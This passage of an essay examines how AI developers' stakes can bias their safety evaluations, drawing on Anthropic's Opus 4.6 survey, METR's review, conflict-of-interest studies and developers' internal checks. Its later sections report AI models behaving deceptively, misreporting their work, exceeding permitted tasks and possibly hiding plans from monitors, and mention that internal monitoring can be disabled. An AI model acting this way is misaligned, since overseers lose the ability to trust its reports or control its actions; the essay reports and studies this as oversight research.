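If the company goes back only to the people who said yes, it removes the 2 mistaken yeses but never finds the 1.2 mistaken noes. Every correction is right, but the count goes from 0.8 too high to 1.2 too low, which is further from the truth.

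Checking only the yes answers doesn't always do harm. If none of the 16 respondents really thought yes, the first count would contain about 3 mistaken yeses, and checking them would correct the count to zero. Anthropic's survey may have been close to this. If all five of its yeses were mistakes, about three people in ten answered wrongly. Someone who really did think yes would have had a similar chance of answering no and not being followed up, but the chance that two such people would both have done so is only about one in ten. The survey could therefore easily have missed one genuine yes, but probably not several.

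That conclusion depends on the follow-ups having been neutral. METR pointed out that an employee may feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it had only summaries of what people said.

A developer's stake in the result can influence which answers its staff check, because people check the answers that surprise them, and what surprises them depends on what they expected. Anthropic's staff did have real inconsistencies to clear up, but they could have found inconsistent "no" answers only by looking for them.

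### From sixteen answers to "none"

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic then wrote in its February Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR's more accurate version was that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

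The Risk Report also left out the word "modest" from the survey's question about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so staff appeared to have ruled out more than they had. METR considered this omission minor.

The system card gave the original split of 11, 3 and 2 in its detailed account of the survey, but its summary gave the result as 0 of 16. The Risk Report, which mattered more for the company's overall judgement of risk, did not mention that five people had first answered differently.

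Other doubts also became less visible in the summary. In the system card, Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold. The Risk Report's summary table says the model is "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. Both statements can be true, because automating a whole field is much harder than doing a beginner's job. The report later says it had become harder to rule out that the model could do even the beginner's job, but somebody who reads only the table will see "far from" and "very low". Whoever writes a summary leaves out what seems settled to them, and a doubt seems settled sooner if they hoped it would go away.

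### What METR concluded

In May 2026 METR reported that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but found the evidence for this conclusion inadequate. If it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and the experience made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey. It also objected to Anthropic's use of AI research as an early indicator for research in every other field. METR thought this was probably right, but said it needed an argument.

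Two other sources of evidence persuaded METR: its own testing of Opus 4.6, and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

This supports Anthropic's conclusion more than its method. The months of public use came after the company decided to release the model, so they could not have informed that decision. A model that a company keeps to itself never gets any public use. The same survey, run on a more capable model, could have produced the same "none".

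METR published two versions of the review. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version drops that point and the one about "modest", because METR expected Anthropic to correct both in the Risk Report. METR advised readers to use the original. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication during this pilot, but METR reports that it removed nothing.)

### Rewording the threshold

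The threshold itself changed in the same month. In the system card, Anthropic had compared Opus 4.6 with a single entry-level researcher. In the Risk Report, the first under a new version of its safety framework, Anthropic asked whether a model could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" in fields that affect international security.

The new threshold is harder to cross by replacing researchers, because a model would have to replace a top team rather than a beginner. But a model can now also cross it by greatly speeding up human researchers, which the old framework treated as a separate, higher level. METR thought Anthropic's argument did not account for this change. Ruling out full automation does not rule out an enormous speed-up, which could happen if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

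The change did not affect the finding that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, since a model that can't do a beginner's job can't replace a top team. It matters more for the models that followed. Anthropic had written in the system card that models in the near future would, with high probability, be able to cross the old threshold. The company might have dropped that threshold because it measured the wrong thing, or because its models were about to reach it. Outsiders can't tell which, and the people who made the decision may not be sure. Anthropic's current framework words the threshold differently again.

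### What has changed since 2025

Stein-Perlman was writing about earlier reports, and some of his complaints no longer apply to Anthropic. For most of its tests of dangerous capabilities, the Opus 4.6 system card explains what the test measures, gives a threshold and reports the result. It also identifies the evidence behind the decision, which is how outsiders knew to look at the survey. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a section of examples where the model fell short of the company's researchers, along with notes on how the company interprets its key threshold.

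Anthropic also reported the next staff survey differently. According to the post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic published these first answers without holding follow-up conversations, though it suspected that such conversations would have lowered the numbers, as they had before.

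They might have, but the only precedent was a round in which Anthropic followed up only with people who had said yes, which can only lower the count. The change also makes the two surveys hard to compare. The share of people who first answered yes was about the same both times, at roughly three in ten, but a reader who compares the published "none of 16" with five of 18 will see a sharp rise in concern.

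More outsiders now see the evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

Anthropic's reporting has improved, but it hasn't replaced the tests that the company's models have outgrown. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research by themselves. The company therefore has to rely more on judgement just as it becomes more important to know what those models can do. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report, but Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

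## How far a stake shifts the reading of the same evidence

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a stake is to give identical evidence to people who differ only in which side they are on. Researchers have done this with psychologists, students and auditors. Nobody seems to have done it with AI developers, so any estimate for them has to come from other fields.

A stake can lead people to misread evidence or to misreport it. They misread it when they reach a mistaken conclusion that suits them and believe it. They misreport it when they know better and publish something else. The published report may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, because people who misread the evidence have no better conclusion hidden in their files.

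### The same files, scored for different sides

American courts often ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous a sex offender is, and either the prosecution or the defence may hire these experts. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether the experts' answers depend on which side hires them. They trained experts from 15 states on two standard scoring tools, then paid them to score offenders' files for what they thought was a real legal case. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to work for the prosecution or for the defence. All 108 experts scored the same main files.

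One of the tools was a psychopathy checklist that runs from 0 to 40. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average. When the researchers compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time.

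The largest gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

A three-point difference on this 40-point checklist matters near a cutoff. A score of 30 or more usually counts as the danger zone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defence's experts give an offender an average score of 27.5, the prosecution's give him an average of 30.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 3.5. Then 24% of the defence's experts would put him in the danger zone, compared with 56% of the prosecution's.

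The experiment compared the two sides with each other rather than with neutral experts, so it can't show which side's scores shifted. Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased. When the researchers sent participants their scores, people in the public sector thought private practitioners would be the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts blamed younger ones.

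Real cases show a similar pattern. University of Toronto's *Psychopathy test used in Canadian courts unreliable, prone to bias* describes a study of 3,315 Canadian cases in which scores on the same checklist differed depending on who had retained the expert. But as *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, such field studies can't explain why. Lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. Murrie's experiment removed that possibility by assigning experts to sides. An AI company's staff are exposed to both effects, since they chose to work there and now answer to their employer.

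*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments that help show when the bias arises. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement.

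Students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher on average than those playing the driver when they knew their roles before reading the testimony, but about $6,900 higher when they learned their roles afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the others. Most of the bias therefore seems to arise during reading, as people notice the facts that help them and find fault with the rest. The participants were students working on a single case, but the result is relevant to AI developers because their analysts always know who employs them before they read the logs.

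### Paying people to be right

In the first of three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, and the investor's auditors approved it 21% of the time.

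The difference is modest and only just statistically significant. A second measure, the auditors' own estimates of the right figures, differed in the same direction, but not significantly. But a single sentence about an imaginary client produced the gap, even though these auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Because the cases had no correct answers, the experiment can't show which group was right.

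The other two experiments did have a benchmark. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public for each and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, all with the same information about a company. The advisers first advised their clients, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. In the first of these experiments, the advisers earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million valuation given by a panel of professors.

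The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They had nothing to gain by exaggerating in private, so they apparently believed what they wrote. They had some idea that they were biased, but underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

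In the last experiment, the advisers could bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. More than half took the bet, but only a quarter were that close.

How the advisers earned their money made little difference. Those on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, showed about as much bias as those who shared in their client's profits. Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to someone with a known preference mattered more than the money. That may be right, but they had only about nine advisers for each combination of side and pay scheme, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. (Pay did matter to auditors in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid.)

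These experiments are the best evidence that people can misread evidence without lying about it. The earlier *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If so, neither telling a developer's safety team to be objective nor offering it a modest reward for accuracy will achieve much.

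### How much analysts disagree with nothing at stake

A gap between two readings doesn't prove that either reader is biased, since honest analysts disagree too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured how much they disagree by giving 29 research teams the same data on football players and asking whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players.

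Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. The teams had made different but defensible choices about statistical methods and what to adjust for, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor their prior expectations explained much of the spread.

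When results vary this much, a stake can influence which one is chosen. Suppose a client who hoped for "no significant effect" had hired three of the 29 teams at random. There is a 69% chance that at least one of them would have reported that result. All three teams would have been honest, and the client would only have had to find that team's analysis the most convincing. A single analyst can do the same thing by trying three methods in an afternoon and keeping the one that seems most sensible, probably without noticing that the result influenced her choice.

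The football question was also fairly easy, because it was clearly worded and the teams had a fixed dataset. Whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack is much less clearly defined.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has by far the largest body of evidence on interested parties testing their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

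The review distinguishes a trial's results, such as how many patients recovered, from its conclusions, which are the authors' interpretation of those results. Company-sponsored studies had favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Those two ratios are too close, given the uncertainty in each, to show that conclusions are more slanted than results. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. This is better evidence that conclusions are more slanted, though only six papers had looked at it.

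Most of the difference is therefore in the results before anyone interprets them. The usual measures of study quality don't explain it either. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients randomly, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient was getting. A company can run a careful trial and still improve its chances of a good result by choosing a weak rival drug or a convenient dose, much as a developer can choose a test that its model will fail.

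A reader can't tell from a ratio of 1.27 how far to discount a sponsored result, because companies may also be testing better drugs. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials are favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of the independent trials are then favourable, and a favourable result raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to 80%. With a ratio of 1.27, about 64% of sponsored trials would be favourable.

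If all the extra favourable results are for drugs that don't work, a favourable sponsored trial raises the estimated chance that the drug works only to 63%. But if sponsored trials are as reliable as independent ones, and companies pick more promising drugs to test, a favourable result means a 91% chance that the drug works. The review's evidence is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both. Cochrane concluded that an industry bias exists, but rated its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low. It had only four papers on harms, the most relevant comparison for safety testing, and could conclude almost nothing about them.

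### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

A single case can show more clearly how a company deals with a warning. In 1999 American regulators approved Vioxx, the drug company Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, which was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with one of those older drugs, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had half as many serious stomach problems but more than four times as many heart attacks.

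VIGOR had no placebo group, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The paper that reported the trial in 2000 adopted the naproxen explanation, which favored Vioxx. This was plausible, because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have been preventing about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

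The paper also left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx, according to *Expression of Concern* (2005) by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors at the journal that had published it. Including them raised the count on Vioxx from 17 to 20, against 4 in the comparison group, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. The editors had assumed that the authors learned of the three cases too late to include them. But a memo subpoenaed by lawyers suing Merck showed that at least two authors had known four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before submitting it.

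Outsiders raised concerns in 2001, after the US Food and Drug Administration had made fuller data public. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that an analysis published in 2002 used those data to show a significant increase in serious clotting events. The trial that settled the matter compared Vioxx with a placebo, which couldn't have protected anyone's heart. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* reports that, among 2,600 patients, 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9% of those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug, which some 20 million Americans had taken, on 30 September 2004. In *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*, Karha and Topol (2004) call this the largest prescription drug withdrawal in history.

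Leaving out the three heart attacks looks like misreporting by the authors who knew about them. The naproxen explanation may have been a misreading, since people at Merck could well have believed it. But it did more damage than the omission, because readers who accepted it would have been as reassured about 20 heart attacks as about 17, when even 17 were good reason to worry if the explanation was in doubt.

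A developer can explain away a test result in the same way. One analyst in the earlier hacking example did this by pointing out that the practice networks had no security staff. Repeating the test with security staff would show whether she was right, but a team that already agrees with her will feel little urgency to repeat it.

Merck's critics had interests as well. When several of them published *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a reply objected that they had worked on the litigation at the request of people suing the company, and that their account sounded like a plaintiff's opening statement. The original paper still left out three heart attacks, but the critics' interests are a reason to want outside reviewers whose own interests are known.

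### What the raw data changed in Study 329

Another drug trial shows what outsiders can find once they get the original records. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329, which compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older antidepressant, imipramine, and a placebo in 275 teenagers. The 2001 paper on the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi, 2015).

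In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial using the company's original plan. On a standard depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. In the plan, the company had treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter to patients. Paroxetine beat placebo by 1.6 points, which could easily have been chance, and did no better than placebo on the plan's other measures of effectiveness.

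The 2001 paper reported significant benefits only on four measures that weren't in the plan. According to the company's internal report, staff chose these measures about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm this, but never got one.

Their effectiveness figures matched those in the company's internal report. Nobody had miscalculated, so an outsider could have found the problem by reading that report and the trial plan, without seeing any patient records.

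The company's staff sorted the doctors' descriptions of side effects into standard categories and filed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the descriptions without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They used a system that stays closer to the doctors' own words and has categories for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. The recoding required the original descriptions as well as the company's totals.

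They also needed the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient, to check whether the descriptions were complete. GSK provided about 77,000 pages of them, but only through a remote desktop so awkward that in practice one person had to do the work. The team checked the forms of 93 patients, mostly people who had dropped out, and found 50 side effects missing from the company's listings: 23 among patients on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on placebo. Part of that difference arose because they checked more forms for paroxetine than for placebo. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they opened.

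The reanalysis concluded that paroxetine was ineffective and unsafe in this trial. Its authors admitted that they might look biased too, since doubts about the original paper had brought some of them together. To guard against this, they followed the company's own plan, did their coding blind and made the data available. They ran no statistical tests on the harms, so their conclusion about safety depends more on judgement than their conclusion about effectiveness.

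Study 329 is hard to classify as either misreading or misreporting. GSK maintained that the 2001 paper "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of the clinical investigators who wrote it. If that is true, they misread a trial whose main results were negative. But New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, and Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) notes that the company was fined $3 billion in 2012, partly for fraudulently promoting paroxetine. Outsiders had the trial records, so they could correct the paper without settling what its authors had believed.

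### Exxon's forecasts

Scientists at the oil company Exxon are a clearer case of people who read the evidence well. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature forecasts they reported between 1977 and 2003, in internal documents and scientific papers, with what happened. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average they predicted 0.2°C of warming per decade, and they were about as accurate as the forecasts of independent scientists.

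In public, ExxonMobil stressed the uncertainty of climate science and cast doubt on climate models. It denies misleading people, and two of the three authors had previously accused it of doing so. But anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record, and their accuracy shows that a large financial stake did not stop the company's scientists from getting the science right.

Fines, whistleblower protections and subpoenas can work against misreporting, because somebody in the company knows that the published version is wrong. The Vioxx memo came out through a subpoena. An outside reader who compared Exxon's internal forecasts with its public statements would have seen the mismatch without knowing any climate science.

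None of this does much to prevent misreading. If investigators had seized the private valuations of the advisers in Moore's experiments, they would have found figures biased in the same direction as the advice to clients, along with sincere reasons for them. To correct a misreading, somebody without the stake has to examine the underlying evidence and form a separate view. If the test was badly chosen, they may also have to run a better one.

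A developer can both misread evidence and misreport it. Its safety team might misread an ambiguous test as mildly reassuring, and its communications staff might then drop the word "mildly" from the published report. An outside reader who compared the team's memo with the report would catch only the omission.

### How well the numbers carry over to AI developers

The measured biases are mostly moderate. The earlier example allows a rough estimate of how they affect a developer's reassurances. In that example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a neutral reader raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Suppose readers' impressions of a model follow a bell curve, and a stake makes every model look somewhat safer. The largest gap between the two opposing sides in Murrie's experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, so a single side may have moved by about half that.

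| How far the stake shifts the reading | Dangerous models that get an alarm | Estimate of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 80% | 5% |
| Half of Murrie's largest gap | 66% | 8% |
| All of it | 50% | 11% |
| Twice the gap | 20% | 17% |

A bias of the size Murrie measured would therefore weaken a developer's reassurances without making them worthless. In the earlier example, the reader who wanted good news had a bias about twice as large as the largest gap in the experiment, and that reader's reassurances lowered the estimate only to 17%. But Murrie measured bias only in scoring. A developer also chooses the test, decides when to stop pushing the model and writes the summary. If scoring and these three tasks each shifted the result in the same direction by half of Murrie's largest gap, the combined bias would be enough to produce the same 17%.

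Probably the best reason to expect a larger bias among AI developers is that the methods for testing AI models are less settled than those the forensic experts used. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias in Murrie's experiment was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools. Even that tool was a well-studied checklist, and in research settings two experts using it score the same person within two points of each other 92% of the time. Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a model could speed up AI research, and a developer that falls back on a staff survey, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, is using a method even more subjective than that checklist.

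AI developers also make decisions faster than drug companies do. Nearly four years passed between the VIGOR paper and the withdrawal of Vioxx, and correcting Study 329 took 14. Those delays did great harm, but the drugs stayed the same while outsiders examined them. AI developers replace their models within months, so a correction that takes even one year will probably come after the company has replaced the model. Moving fast may also make the original misreading worse, because a team with a week left to decide has less time to test a convenient explanation.

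The main reason to expect a smaller bias is that many people at AI companies fear the harm themselves. Some joined because they were worried about AI. A safety researcher who underestimates a model's danger may be among the people it hurts, whereas a forensic expert who underestimates an offender's danger will probably never hear about it. None of the experiments included people like these researchers, and the $3 that Moore and colleagues offered for accuracy is a poor substitute for fear of a catastrophe.

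But fear doesn't always make people more cautious about their own product. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is dangerous, and that her employer is more careful than its rivals, has another reason to want her employer to stay ahead. She may then be drawn to a reassuring reading of its latest model for reasons unrelated to money. That would fit the finding that advisers on a flat fee were about as biased as the rest, though it is a guess until someone tests it on people who assess their own employer's models.

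A developer could test this with a version of Murrie's experiment. It could give the same anonymised test results to two groups of its own analysts, tell one group that the results came from the company's next model and the other that they came from a rival's, and compare the ratings. Surveying safety staff about their fears wouldn't settle the question, because the advisers in Moore's experiments knew they were biased but badly misjudged by how much.

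## What a developer can do to check itself

An outsider with no stake in a model can still misjudge it, for instance because they lack the developer's knowledge of how it was trained. Developers have also set up internal checks meant to partly substitute for outside scrutiny, and in 2026 one developer withheld a finished model because of its own test results.

### What the developer has that outsiders lack

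A developer knows how its model was trained. In a pilot sabotage risk report published in October, Anthropic (2025) assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4 might deliberately undermine the people relying on it. The company argued, in part, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its plans because they tended to show up in the reasoning it writes out before acting. But Anthropic also disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning, which an outsider could have tested Opus 4 for months without learning.

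The developer also holds the logs. When Anthropic found that its bioweapon filters had not been running on its contractors' chats, it could have another model review every message the contractors had typed. To do the same, an outside investigator would have needed a copy of 133 million exchanges.

A developer can act on a problem at once. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

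Some evidence is also dangerous to share. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, notes that there are simple ways to switch off the company's internal monitoring. Anthropic described them only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

Finally, if a model causes harm, victims can sue the developer and customers can leave, while an outside reviewer who wrongly called the model safe loses some reputation at most. This gives the developer a reason to judge the model's safety correctly, though this reason is weaker for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

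### The industry's view of outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, argues in a report on third-party assessments that they can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh view.

The Forum gives outsiders three jobs. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, and lend expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work well, that it takes a lot of time and computing power, and that repeating a test exactly may be impossible if doing so would expose trade secrets.

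The same report contains good evidence that internal work needs checking. It says that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the original team ran a test. It also says that reviewers of safety arguments commonly find developers treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, or dismissing data that don't support their conclusion.

The Forum is right that outsiders can't replace internal teams, but those teams may still need their help. Its advice on when to involve outsiders is also partly circular. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might need independent testing as well. But at that stage, the developer is usually the one who decides how near the model is. Anthropic's documents gave different impressions of how near Opus 4.6 was, so the amount of outside testing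 could depend on which document the company relied on.

### A team told to attack the argument

A developer can ask some of its own staff to find fault with a conclusion before publishing it. Anthropic did this for its pilot report, which concluded that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by a member of the team behind the report, explains that the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team had access to all the information the report's team had. The stress-testing team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote what was essentially a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. METR, which reviewed the report from outside, also agreed with the conclusion.

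The reviewers could also read everything Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and the company asked them whether each redaction was appropriate. This check is useful because a developer can easily describe an embarrassing passage as commercially sensitive. Anthropic published their review with the report. Anthropic largely agreed with both sets of reviewers, but it didn't accept every concern and published without waiting for a consensus.

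The pilot was a weak test of whether such a team can stop a launch. Customers had been using Opus 4 since May 2025, and Anthropic had already decided that the model fell below the threshold at which its policy requires such a report. If the reviewers had rejected the conclusion, the company would have been embarrassed but would have had no launch to cancel.

An internal team is good at finding factual errors and weak arguments, but it is less likely to question what everybody at the company takes for granted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 risk reports each contain one serious flaw, which is an ordinary mistake in 60 of them and an assumption the whole company shares in the other 40. An internal team that catches 70% of the ordinary mistakes and none of the shared assumptions leaves 58 flawed reports. A second internal team of the same quality would reduce that to about 45. An outsider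 who caught only half of the remaining flaws of each kind would instead reduce the 58 to 29.

Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft of its August 2026 report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes. The review described the section on misalignment as largely faithful, but found part of it "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave.

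Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It then published the report with the review attached. This at least informed readers of the problem, but a reviewer with the power to delay publication could have had it fixed.

Some developers may not have a separate team to do this. Zvi recalls Elon Musk saying that his company xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. But people responsible for safety can still be poor critics of their own work.

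### Criteria written beforehand, and people who can say no

A developer that writes down in advance which results would count as dangerous will find it harder to explain them away later. If it has promised to act at a score of 60%, staff who see 65% have to act, break the promise, or change the rule. If the company publishes both versions of the rule, outsiders can see the change.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August 2026 the company reported that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but the same result seems to cross the old threshold.

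Zvi no longer takes developers' safety thresholds literally. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it, and that if a model is obviously dangerous, the developer will act even if no threshold requires it. He thinks developers have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he wants them to honour thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, because people in a rush to launch will always find reasons why it doesn't. Written criteria also can't catch dangers their writers didn't foresee.

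A safety committee is meant to supply the authority that a written rule lacks. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release. Such a committee can also settle disputes that staff can't. Anthropic had such a dispute in August 2026, when senior people argued both for and against raising the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models. But a committee mostly knows what staff tell it. Members who had relied on Anthropic's February report, for example, would not have learned that five people in the staff survey had at first given more worrying answers.

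A developer can also check a model earlier, before its own staff start using it. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which the model must go through before staff can use it internally. This covers a period when outsiders usually see nothing. How much the evaluation catches depends on what it tests and on whether the developer still enforces it when it badly needs the model.

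### When doubt counts as crossing the threshold

A developer can also decide to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule that out. In the earlier hacking example, the company would apply the stronger safeguards without having to decide which analyst was right.

Anthropic did something like this for Opus 4.6. It explained in its *Sabotage Risk Report* that it was applying its higher standard to all its stronger models to avoid relying on subjective judgements about what they could do. OpenAI did the same in August 2026, when it required its strictest security for all work on Astra because the models "may have" reached its critical level of hacking ability. It kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard.

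Of the internal checks, this one does the most to remove the advantage of a convenient interpretation. An analyst who wants good news now has to show that the danger is absent, which is much harder than showing that a result is ambiguous.

But the rule only works if somebody admits to being in doubt. People as overconfident as the advisers in Moore's experiments wouldn't trigger it, because they would feel sure. Unnecessary delays also set the company back, and each one gives people there a reason to weaken the rule.

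### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first.

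Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing them. This persistence may be part of the same problem, since a model that pushes through obstacles will sometimes push through deliberate ones. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get the balance right.

OpenAI could easily have convinced itself to launch the model. The model was more capable, and OpenAI could have presented its faults, which were matters of degree, as ordinary bugs to fix in an update. Nobody outside the company would have known about the test results, at least until customers encountered the same behaviour.

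The decision was less of a sacrifice than it looks, however. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and another incident after it knowingly released such a model would have been very damaging. Caution can also help a developer keep staff. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused training in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

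The delay was also short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers got their upgrade two to seven weeks later than planned. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

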